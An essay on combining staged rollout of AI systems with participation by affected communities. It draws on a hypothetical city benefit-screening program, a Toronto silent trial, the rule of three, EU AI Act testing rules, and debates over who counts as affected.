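# Involving affected communities in staged AI deployment, and the limits when errors cannot be undone

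## Staged deployment, participation and the argument for combining them

Staged deployment means introducing a system in steps of increasing exposure, with a decision before each step. Participation means that the people whose lives the system can change help to design it, test it or decide about it. The two ideas developed separately, staging mostly in medicine and participation in trade unions and city planning. Several writers on technology now recommend combining them.

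### A city screens benefit claims

A hypothetical city pays housing benefit to forty thousand households. It has bought a program that reads each new application and flags those that look likely to contain a mistake or fraud, so that a caseworker checks them before the city pays. A family whose application is wrongly flagged waits weeks for rent money it was entitled to.

The city introduces the program in stages rather than everywhere at once. It first runs the program on three years of closed files, where nobody's money depends on the result, and compares the flags with what caseworkers found at the time. Next, in a silent trial, the program processes live applications as they arrive, but its flags go into a locked file and influence no decision. Caseworkers in one district then see the flags and act on them for six months before the city extends the program to every district.

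Each of these steps is a *stage*, described by whom it exposes, for how long and with what consequences. A *gate* is the decision between two stages to go on, change the system, pause or stop, and officials make it by weighing everything they have learned. A *stopping rule* is a condition that the city fixes in advance and that ends a stage as soon as it is met. For example, the city might write down, before the district pilot starts, that the pilot ends if more than one in twenty flagged families has waited over a month for money that the city owed them. Because the rule is fixed in advance, nobody can keep the pilot going in its fourth month by arguing that the numbers will improve.

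*Affected people* are those whose lives the system's outputs or failures can change, whether or not they use it. Caseworkers use the program, but a wrong flag can also affect applicants, their children and their landlords, who never see it. Affected people can be *co-designers*, who help to shape the system. For example, a woman who sublets a room explains that people like her have no lease in their own name, so a missing lease is a poor warning sign. They can also be *evaluators*, who judge what the system does, as when former applicants review anonymous flags from the silent trial and mark the ones that a phone call would have cleared up. Or they can be *decision-makers* at the gate, where their authority may be advice (officials hear them), consent (officials need their permission) or a veto (they can stop the decision).

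A participation process can include many meetings and still leave it unclear who took part. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began scoring families for the risk of child maltreatment whenever its hotline received a call alleging it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the official record, describes a four-year process with an external ethical review, two evaluations and six community meetings specific to the project. The study finds that "community" came to mean service providers in those documents, which do not record anyone receiving, considering or rejecting what other researchers had learned from affected families as input to the design. A study of documents cannot show whether those families' concerns reached the designers informally.

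### Where the two ideas come from

Participatory design began in Norwegian factories. In 1970 the Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to look at computers from the workers' point of view, and it ran a project with researchers from 1971 to 1973. According to *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995), the project produced textbooks, training courses and technology agreements with employers, the first at the firm Viking Askim in 1973. Sweden then adopted a law on workplace democracy in 1976, and *The Origins and Myths of the Swedish Model of Workplace Democracy* (Hedin, 2015) notes that the government presented it as the "reform of the century". Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 stressed workers' participation in designing the systems used to plan their work.

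According to *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996), these workers' representatives considered every aspect of a system and its planned deployment, under labour agreements that guaranteed them significant control over the outcome. At a Swedish locomotive repair shop, for example, a union called in researchers because its members felt that a new planning system allotted too little time to certain tasks. The union and the researchers traced the dispute to two assumptions behind the system: that work could be deskilled and that only management should do the planning. The union then carried out its own study of production and used the results in bargaining.

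Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, concluded that the approach had not greatly changed daily practice in ordinary workplaces. Their main case is UTOPIA, an early 1980s project in which graphic workers and researchers designed a newspaper layout system, partly by using paper boxes as mock mice and laser printers. The newspaper Aftonbladet bought the technology, but its management refused the new organisation of work, which was an equally important aim of the project, and the journalists' union opposed it too. Bjerknes and Bratteteig add that UTOPIA served the graphic workers at the expense of the women who typed up the journalists' copy. The unions had real power where an agreement backed it, but that power belonged to organised workers with an employer they could bargain with. People who apply for housing benefit usually have no comparable agreement, organisation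 or bargaining partner.

The standard terms for such differences in power come from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as "a categorical term for citizen power" and sorted the practices of federal urban programmes into eight rungs. She called rungs 1 and 2 non-participation, 3 to 5 tokenism and 6 to 8 citizen power. The right-hand column applies the rungs to the invented city.

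| Rung | What happens | In the benefits city |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to win support | A claimants' board signs a letter of endorsement |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to "cure" the participants | Applicants attend a course on honest form-filling |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | Every household gets a leaflet |
| 4. Consultation | People give opinions, with no assurance of effect | The city holds a public hearing |
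| 5. Placation | People advise, officials decide | Two claimants join a panel of fifteen |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate with officials | The gate opens only if both sides agree |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats | Claimants have the majority at the gate |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens manage the programme | A claimants' association runs the screening |

Arnstein knew that she was simplifying. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and that the real world might need 150 rungs. Consultation, a low rung on her ladder, can change a programme, though it doesn't guarantee change. In one of her own cases, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents, who paid high prices in local shops, needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed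 to set up credit institutions instead.

Most participatory work on AI seems to give people only limited influence. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Most of the projects consulted people on particular settings of a system and left the key design decisions to others.

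The best-known model for staged deployment is the drug trial. US rules divide the study of an untested drug into three phases, which generally follow one another but may overlap (*Phases of an investigation*, in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations). Phase 1 is the first use in humans, under close monitoring. Phase 2 usually involves no more than several hundred people. Phase 3 requires preliminary evidence that the drug works and usually involves up to several thousand. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) finds that the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, the classic medical ethics codes for research on humans, also require experimenters to be able and willing to end an experiment.

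The early example in AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the company's own account. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and used the nine months to monitor online forums, study bias and the detection of machine-written text, and give four outside institutions access for research. It found minimal evidence of misuse, but noted that state-level actors are hard to observe. Meanwhile, outsiders replicated the model, and one group published its version.

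GPT-2 differs from the benefits city in two ways. Anybody could download the small model from the first day, and each later stage brought a stronger model, while the city keeps its program the same and extends it to more people. OpenAI also made every decision itself after talking to researchers, companies and activists, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report. A developer can also lose control over who has access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

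### The argument in seven premises

Van de Poel comes closest to a full argument for combining staged deployment with participation. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma: while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows its social effects, and by the time those effects are clear, society has organized itself around it. Better forecasts cannot remove every surprise, so van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment that should proceed gradually and under sixteen conditions. These include monitoring, deliberate scaling up, the ability to stop, approval by democratically legitimate bodies, influence for the experiment's subjects over how it runs and when it stops, and harm that is reversible or, failing that, compensated. He does not require each person's informed consent, because it may be impossible to find everyone a technology affects and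 because each of them would then have a veto. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies his framework to AI at work.

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) goes further in giving communities power. It proposes five phases, from framing the problem to maintenance, with community veto rights and shared checkpoints throughout. The proposal drew on four workshops in Montréal with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. No lay citizens attended, and the authors say nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice.

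Spelled out, the case for participatory staged deployment has seven premises.

1. Affected people know things about a system's effects that its builders do not, and they have a right to a say.
2. An early stage exposes few people to limited harm.
3. The harms of full use appear in the early stage.
4. People can trace those harms to the system.
5. Those who take part speak for those whom the system would harm.
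6. What they say can change or stop the rollout.
7. Stopping still prevents or repairs the harm.

The argument for combining staged deployment with community participation is that it leads to better and more legitimate decisions than a single launch or a staged rollout run by experts alone.

The first premise combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Delgado and colleagues call the corresponding motives instrumental (participation leads to better results) and normative (including people is simply right). *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues strongly for the instrumental claim, saying that projects that lack the knowledge of those directly affected rest on the views of technocrats or elites, and fail. The subletter's explanation of leases is a small example of such knowledge. The normative claim would hold even if she had told the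 city nothing new, because it rests on the idea that people should have a voice in decisions that affect them, which political theorists call the all-affected principle.

The comparison with a single launch rests on premises 2, 3, 4 and 7. If they hold, the city learns from the district pilot what would go wrong everywhere, with a fraction of the damage and in time to act. That would be true even if the city consulted nobody, so the comparison with experts also needs premises 1, 5 and 6. Premise 5 matters because forty thousand households cannot all take part in the decision at each gate. A few people will speak for them, or a *proxy* will, meaning a person, organisation or model that stands in for affected people who do not take part themselves. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, would begin with the people most likely to suffer harm, whereas organisers of citizens' assemblies draw a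 random sample of the public, and the two methods can select quite different people.

Premises 6 and 7 are partly about timing. According to *Reality Check* (2025), engagement can reveal bad effects before deployment and help reduce harms before they become entrenched. Yet *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review of available tools, found few for affected communities, and many of those are for monitoring systems that are already running, when harm may have begun.

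### Errors that put the argument under strain

An *irreversible error* causes harm that nobody can undo or compensate for after people discover it. A *catastrophic error* causes so much harm that no later benefit or correction can make up for it. A *hard-to-attribute error* causes harm that people cannot easily trace to the system, either in individual cases or at all. The worst disasters may combine all three, but each can occur without the others.

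Suppose a sorting program in the city archive sends a family's only photographs to the shredder. The error is irreversible because nobody can bring the pictures back, but the log records exactly what happened and the loss is small by any public measure.

Irreversibility depends on the kind of harm and not its size, so an error can be large enough to be catastrophic even when the harm is of a kind that can be undone. Examples of such errors are harder to construct, because most harm on that scale includes deaths. One would be a trading program that loses a whole country's pension savings in one afternoon. The cause is on record, and a bank transfer would repay any single pensioner, but the total is more than the program could earn back or the state could repay.

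For the last case, suppose the benefits program described earlier delays applicants with two surnames by three days on average. Applications run late for many reasons, so no family has cause to suspect the software. If somebody did find the pattern, the city could pay each affected applicant a few euros and correct the fault the same week.

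## What a stage can and cannot show

Premises 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together, because an early stage should expose few people to limited harm and yet already show the harms of full use. If nobody acts on a system's outputs, those outputs can hardly hurt anyone, but nobody learns how acting on them affects people. Evidence about harm improves from stage to stage largely because the system reaches more people.

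### Past data and silent trials

Exposure is lowest in a retrospective test, in which developers run the system on old cases whose outcomes they already know. In the benefits city, the old cases are the three years of closed files, and the main danger to applicants is a leak of their data. The program's flags can match the caseworkers' findings and still be wrong, because a mistake that every caseworker overlooked isn't in the record. Old files also reflect how an office stored its data at the time, which may change before the system goes live.

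A silent trial can reveal such a change. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The patients were infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that develops when urine drains poorly. In some children the swelling goes away by itself, while others need surgery. To tell which children need it, doctors usually repeat an ultrasound scan every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests with catheters and radioactive tracers. The researchers had built a program that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery.

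The researchers measured how well the program separated the two groups using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random scan of a kidney that later needed surgery than to a random scan of one that didn't. A perfect program has an AUROC of 1.0, and one that guesses has 0.5. On past scans that the researchers had kept out of training, the program reached 0.90.

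From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the program on new patients' scans while the doctors treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the cut-off score the researchers had chosen, the program flagged every kidney, including those that needed no surgery.

The researchers first suspected that the new patients were different. These infants were younger, averaging 35 weeks old rather than 61, and the problem was more often on the right side. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The cause was the image format. The original scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new scans as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. Because the researchers had used these same scans to find the fault, they retrained the program on both sets and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, in which the AUROC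 was 0.91. No prediction influenced any child's treatment in either trial.

The retrospective test could not have caught this fault because its files had the same format as the training files. The silent trial was also a fair test because surgeons did not see the predictions. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the child went on to have surgery, so a warning that surgeons saw might have prompted the operation that made it count as correct.

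The trial could not show how the program would affect patients, because doctors did not see its flags. In the second trial, the program flagged 97% of the kidneys that were later operated on, but also 46% of the others. With so many false alarms, doctors might ignore the flags, or they might order more of the invasive tests that the program was meant to reduce.

Kwong and colleagues also gave families a questionnaire after their visits. Of the 44 who answered, 34 most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is what the program predicts, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that AI would replace contact with the doctor. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire had not been formally validated. Its questions covered attitudes to the tool, not errors in its predictions.

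Even this much involvement may be unusual. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, 75 of which met its criteria. Nearly all of these reported AUROC or similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was happening in the clinic, and the review found relatively little discussion of involving stakeholders or of how people would work with the tool. Some teams may have consulted patients without writing about it. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet.

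McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that a silent trial can also engage patients and test whether a system treats local groups fairly. They have set up an international project to write guidance.

### Stages in which people act on the outputs

In a limited pilot, some people act on the outputs for a limited time. Once caseworkers in one district use the flags, a wrong flag can harm a family there and its landlord. The city also learns things it could not learn from a silent trial, such as whether caseworkers phone a flagged family the same day or leave the file until last, and how long the family then waits. Amsterdam, for example, dropped a welfare-screening model after a live pilot.

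Premise 2 needs a qualification, because a pilot limits how many people the system can harm but not how badly it can harm each of them. A family that loses its flat during the pilot has lost as much as one that loses it after the full launch. A smaller pilot also does not reduce some harms, such as those that follow when somebody copies and spreads the system.

A pilot in one district also leaves the city unable to tell what caused a change. If waiting times rise from October to March, the program may be responsible, or the office may simply be busier in winter. A stepped rollout with comparison groups deals with this problem. Suppose the city has ten districts and draws lots for the order in which they start, one each month. In the fourth month, four districts use the program, and waiting times in the other six show roughly how long families would have waited without it. The city can also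 compare each district with its own past. By the tenth month, every applicant in the city is exposed to the program unless officials have halted the rollout.

In medicine, the usual comparison is a randomised trial, which assigns patients or clinics by chance to care with or without the system. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviews 86 such trials, 70 of which reported a positive result on their primary outcome. The true success rate could be lower if disappointing trials are less likely to be published. Most products never reach such a trial. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by early December 2025. Only three had been evaluated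 for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to a registered trial on new patients. Cost is one likely reason. *AI as an intervention* calls randomised trials expensive and recommends silent trials as preparation for them.

The last stage is full use with monitoring. Everybody is now exposed, so rare harms become frequent enough to notice if somebody records them. But once all ten districts use the program, there is no comparison group left to show how applications would fare without it. Monitoring can also start too late. Kwong and colleagues mention the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had already adopted it widely when outside researchers tested it and found that it predicted poorly.

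### When nobody in the pilot comes to harm

Suppose that a pilot with 1,000 people harms none of them, and that the system will later serve 2 million. The system may still be unsafe, and a simple calculation shows how much risk remains.

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of harming each person, independently of what happens to the others. The chance that all *n* people in a pilot escape harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm rate of 0.3% and 1,000 people, this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A system that harms three people in every thousand would therefore get through the pilot without harming anyone about one time in twenty.

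Statisticians conventionally use a 5% cutoff here, so with 95% confidence the pilot rules out rates above 0.3% but no rate below that. In general, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest rate the pilot cannot rule out is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for any *n* above 30.

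| People in the pilot, none harmed | Highest harm rate still possible (95% confidence) | People harmed among 2 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 60 |

The figure of 6,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast, because a harmless system would also produce a pilot without incidents. But lower rates of harm are easier to miss. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a pilot with 1,000 people has a 37% chance of showing no harm, and full use would then harm about 2,000 people. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule by saying that if none of *n* patients had a severe reaction, it would still be quite possible to see three among the next *n*.

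Suppose the benefits city's pilot district has 4,000 of the 40,000 households, and no family there loses its home. By the rule of three, the eviction rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or 30 evictions across the city. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the city would have to observe 30,000 households without an eviction. A pilot of that size would cover three quarters of the households the city serves, which is close to a full rollout.

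Even these numbers hold only if people can tell that the program caused the harm. Families also lose their homes for other reasons, so detecting a few extra evictions among the usual ones requires a much larger sample.

### Harms that a small stage misses

Pilots are good at revealing harms that are common, appear quickly, and affect ordinary cases. The image-format fault in Toronto was one of these, and a few dozen scans would probably have exposed it. For other harms, premise 3 is much weaker than the rule of three suggests, because the rule holds only if the people in the pilot resemble everyone else and any harm shows up before the pilot ends.

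Some harms appear only after a stage has ended. Suppose the program flags a family in May, and the family's rent arrives six weeks late. The landlord says nothing at the time but declines to renew the lease in November, two months after the pilot has ended. The pilot's records show only a short delay. To catch such harms, the city would have to stay in touch with flagged families after the stage ended and delay the next stage until it knew how they had fared.

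A good overall result can hide poor results in a small group. Kwong and colleagues compared their program's results by sex, ultrasound machine and postal area, and reported that it caught over 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group, although they could not calculate this figure for one postal area. The figure for girls was 100%, but the second silent trial contained only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. Six is too few for the shortcut 3/n, but solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 shows that the program could be missing up to 39% of such kidneys. The uncertainty is greater if some of the six scans came from the same child. A larger pilot at the same clinic would reduce it only slowly, so it is more effective to seek out and include more members of the small group.

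Some effects also appear only at scale. Suppose one office handles all appeals against flags and can settle 100 a month. The pilot district produces 40, so every family gets an answer within weeks. When all ten districts use the program, 400 appeals arrive each month and the backlog grows by 300. The pilot's finding that families get a quick answer was accurate, but it stops being true because of the rollout itself.

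People's behaviour may also change once a system becomes routine. During a pilot, caseworkers know that somebody will evaluate their decisions, and they may check each flag carefully. Two years later, with a full inbox and colleagues who have never worked without the program, they may trust a flag more than they should. If applicants learn that a missing lease triggers a check, some will find a lease to attach, and the pilot's error rates will no longer apply. A larger pilot doesn't solve this, because these changes come with time and habit.

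### Linear and adaptive staging

Because each stage leaves so much unknown, it matters a lot whether the plan can still change after a gate. The US National Research Council's *One Step at a Time* (2003) examined this question for underground nuclear waste storage, which has very long-lasting consequences, and distinguished two ways of proceeding in steps.

The National Research Council describes *linear staging* as following "a single, predetermined path to a selected, well-defined end point". The stages are mainly milestones at which managers review costs and schedules, and managers reconsider the path only if compelling evidence requires it. *Adaptive staging* also starts from a plan, but what people learn in one stage determines the next, and they can return to an earlier stage until the project is finished. It requires seven attributes at once: commitment to systematic learning, flexibility,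 reversibility, transparency, auditability, integrity and responsiveness.

Under linear staging, the city in the benefits example would extend the program to the second district on 1 March and use the pilot report to adjust the budget. Under adaptive staging, officials might learn from the pilot that the program wrongly flags people who sublet. They could return to the silent trial with more applications from subletters, or exclude subletters from screening.

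The council called its gates "Decision Points". At each one, the organisation in charge gathers what it has learned, draws up options that include going back, and updates its safety assessment. It publishes the findings and discusses them with stakeholders, who can only advise, then makes its decision and publishes its reasons. The council allowed this review to run alongside the work when a project is going well, so people who are already exposed may remain exposed while officials deliberate.

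The formal reviews were mainly meant to prevent a series of small decisions, each made on narrow grounds, from leading the project onto an unsound path. The benefits city could easily make this mistake. Each new district looks much like the last, so officials approve it without much thought while the city moves its experienced caseworkers to other jobs. When officials find a serious fault in the ninth district, nobody is left who could process the applications by hand. The council therefore wanted fallback positions built into the programme from the start, which for the city would mean paying for trained staff it may never need.

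To help managers choose, the council listed twelve yes-or-no questions and recommended adaptive staging where most of the answers are yes. The questions include whether the project is unprecedented, whether its consequences are slow to develop, whether the public distrusts those in charge, and whether the public expects to take part in decisions. For many AI systems in public services, many of the answers would be yes. The council applied the questions to two space programmes that had both used nearly linear staging. Apollo had two yes answers and landed people on the Moon on schedule. The International Space Station had seven, and its expected cost rose from 8 billion dollars to more than 40 billion for a much less capable station.

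These cases fit the council's view but are weak evidence for it. The two programmes differed in many other ways, including funding and political support, and neither shows how an adaptive project would have done. The council said its recommendations rested on its members' judgement and expertise, not on direct experience with staged approaches.

Officials who can revise everything at a gate can also relax the standard that a pilot has just failed to meet. A stopping rule prevents this. The city can still be flexible if it commits to the rule for ending a stage and leaves open what it will do next.

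### Testing on people under the EU AI Act

European Union law limits the stages in which a high-risk AI system is tested with real people before it goes on the market or into service. Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act govern tests outside *regulatory sandboxes*, which are test environments supervised by a public authority. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, widened the scope of these rules. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that such tests used to be open only to systems that count as high-risk because of a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, policing or decisions on public benefits. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds systems covered by EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

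The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products.

A company that wants to run such a test must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. The company must report any serious incident and act immediately to reduce the danger. If it cannot, it must suspend or end the test. The company is also liable for any damage.

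Article 61 requires informed consent from people before they take part in the test. They must be told what the test is for, how long it will last and how they can ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. This is more than van de Poel demanded for social experiments, and it gives each person control over their own exposure.

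The right to refuse also makes the evidence worse. Applicants who distrust the benefits office are likely to refuse, and they may be the ones whom the program treats badly. The test then covers only willing participants, so the legal protection that premise 2 requires weakens premise 3. The time limit has a similar effect, since even twelve months can be too short for a late rent payment to end in the loss of a home. Article 61 gives applicants the right to refuse only during the test, so it offers them no way to opt out once the city puts the program into regular service.

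The other central safeguard, point (k) of Article 60(4), requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This is easy to arrange for the benefits program, because a caseworker can delete a flag and release the money. But the condition applies to outputs, and reversing an output doesn't always reverse its consequences. Deleting a flag won't return a flat to a tenant if the landlord has already let it to somebody else. An authority could read "effectively" strictly and approve only tests in which the correction comes early enough to prevent the harm, but the text doesn't explicitly require this.

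Police forces may test a system without people's consent where asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people concerned, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. It is hard to see how a force could guarantee no negative effect if officers acted on the outputs, so the exception seems to fit a silent trial best.

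The Omnibus also created a separate regime for AI in vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 60a* (2026), member states may set up their own frameworks for testing such systems. These frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, among them informed consent, the right to withdraw and the time limit, and must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. They need not include point (k), so the Act doesn't require outputs to be reversible in tests where a wrong output can injure someone within a second. There is a practical reason for this omission, since an emergency stop can't be undone once the car behind has crashed into the one that braked.

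## Who counts as affected and who speaks for them

A car that brakes for no reason can injure the driver behind it, who neither bought the system nor agreed to test it. Premise 5 requires participants to speak for people like that driver, but organisers can easily invite others instead, partly because of the words they use for participants.

In the benefits city, the *users* are the caseworkers. The *stakeholders* are everyone with an interest in the program, including the company that sold it, so a stakeholder meeting could be full without including anyone whose rent might arrive late. The *residents* include many people who will never need housing benefit, but not a landlord who lives in the next town. Most of the *general public* will never hear of the program. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about child welfare algorithms. Only caseworkers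 are likely to use these algorithms, but the paper argues that foster youth and foster families should help design them too.

### Whether being affected earns a say

Premise 1 claims that affected people have a right to a say. This claim rests on the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had troubling implications. Under it, a city might need one electorate for schools and another for zoning, people who pay more tax might deserve more votes, and Latin Americans could claim a vote in US elections.

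The main rival to the all-affected principle, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people subject to the authority making the decision. The argument, which goes back to Locke and Rousseau, is that a government owes people influence over what it commands because it can force them to obey.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) contains a counterexample to the all-affected principle. Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will change the lives of all four, yet nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Nozick argues that she has a right to decide and that she ignores no right of the suitors by doing so. He adds that a person with the right to decide may still have to consider how the decision affects others.

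The all-subjected principle handles this case well, because the woman has no authority over her suitors. It does worse with a screening program that harms people who never applied for anything. Suppose a widow in the next town lets a flat to a tenant on housing benefit and pays her own mortgage from the rent. The program wrongly flags the tenant, the rent arrives six weeks late, and the widow misses a payment. The city has no authority over her, so the all-subjected principle gives her no say.

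Nozick might have compared the widow to the people in another of his examples, who borrow a bus for a year and come to depend on it, but get no vote on whether the owner takes it back. She has also come to depend on something that was never promised to her. The tenant is in a stronger position, because the law entitles her to the money and the city has no right to withhold it by mistake. (Nozick opposed redistribution by the state, so he would have rejected the entitlement.) The officials also differ from the woman choosing a husband, because she is deciding about her own life, while they exercise power on behalf of the public.

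The two cases are easier to reconcile if taking someone's interests into account is separate from giving them a share in the decision. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote. They can have a right to speak at a council meeting, or the law can require officials to review how a decision affects them. Laura Valentini, whose chapter they summarise, argues that decision-makers should nearly always take affected interests into account, but that being affected is not enough to give someone a right to take part. She thinks that, as a non-citizen, she was owed some influence over the Brexit referendum because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the United Kingdom, not simply because the result affected her. *Defining the demos* proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving every affected person a vote.

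On this view, the city must count the widow's loss when it decides whether to go on, and perhaps compensate her, but it needn't give her a seat. The tenant has a claim to a seat because the city has power over her and owes her the money. This makes Premise 5 a little easier to satisfy, because the harms to all affected people must be raised at the gate, but not all of those people have to be there.

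### Affected people whom nobody can identify yet

Even so, the city needs to know whom the program affects, which depends on design choices it has yet to make. If the program looks for missing leases, it will delay people who sublet, and if it looks for irregular bank deposits, it will delay street musicians and casual labourers. The city wants affected people to help choose between these designs, but because each design affects different people, whoever draws up the first invitation list has to guess who they will be.

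Robert Goodin's solution is to include almost everybody. His *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is the most influential recent defence of the all-affected principle. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates the principle as covering everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Goodin considers a narrower reading incoherent. The broad reading avoids circularity, because who is included no longer depends on which option wins, but it leads to a worldwide electorate that votes on everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal but grants that it may be politically impossible and, in the world as it is, perhaps even undesirable.

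He also argues that including too many people does no harm. If people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. This works in a large electorate. If 40,000 people oppose the program and 960,000 others toss coins, the opponents will almost certainly win. But on a panel of fifteen, if three affected members oppose the program and the other twelve toss coins, the three need at least five more votes and will fall short about 19% of the time. Panel seats are also scarce, so each one given to an unaffected person is one an affected person can't have. Goodin's principle may be a coherent theory of who should vote, but it doesn't help the city much to decide whom to invite.

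Affected people are even harder to identify when an error is undiscovered, because they may have nothing in common except the feature that the program gets wrong. The image-format fault in Toronto would have harmed children whose scans the hospital saved as PNGs. Before the silent trial, nobody could have invited those children's parents, and the parents didn't know they belonged to such a group. The same is true of the applicants with two surnames in the city benefits case.

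Staging helps somewhat, because after a silent trial the city knows whom the program flags and can invite some of them before the district pilot begins. It can revise the list again at the next gate. But this only brings in people the program's records show to be affected, so it misses those who heard about the flags and never applied.

### Ways of finding participants

In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, the project leads decided who took part, and in 47 they relied on assumptions about people's backgrounds. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Another admitted that the team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those the project was meant to benefit. Only six projects used established relationships with a community to help find participants.

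Too few projects tried anything else to show which method works best. This table lists the biases to expect from how each method works.

| Method | Who tends to take part | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | People with free time, confidence and strong views | Applicants who work evenings or fear the benefits office |
| Random selection | A cross-section of those on the list who accept | Small groups, and anyone who isn't on the list |
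| Community organisations | Staff and active members who have seen many cases | People without an organisation |
| Elected bodies | Politicians who answer to all voters | Groups too small to affect an election, and people who can't vote |
| Paid panels | People who couldn't afford to come otherwise | People who distrust whoever is paying |

Random selection is poor at finding small groups, even though it sounds the fairest. Suppose one adult in twenty lives in a household on housing benefit. A random panel of 25 adults then has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of including none of them. If one adult in a thousand sublets a room and claims benefit, the chance of missing that group is about 98%. Drawing lots among benefit applicants ensures that the first group is included and improves the odds of including subletters, but it excludes everyone who was put off applying.

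Elected bodies have the clearest mandate, and voters can remove them, but a majority may not care what happens to a minority. Anna Stilz, another contributor Fung and Gray introduce, objects to the all-affected principle partly because a minority may have a vote and still be too small to protect itself. A council elected by a whole city could approve the benefits program in good faith because most voters want less fraud and will never wait for a payment.

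Community organisations can bring in people whom a lottery would miss. A tenants' association may know of forty families with the same problem, each of which thinks it was just unlucky. But if the association gets its funding from the city, its director has a reason to avoid criticising the city. Paid panellists have a similar reason if they hope to be invited again. The city could reduce both problems by drawing lots among flagged applicants, paying those who come, and asking several organisations to find people who never applied.

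### People and models that stand in for others

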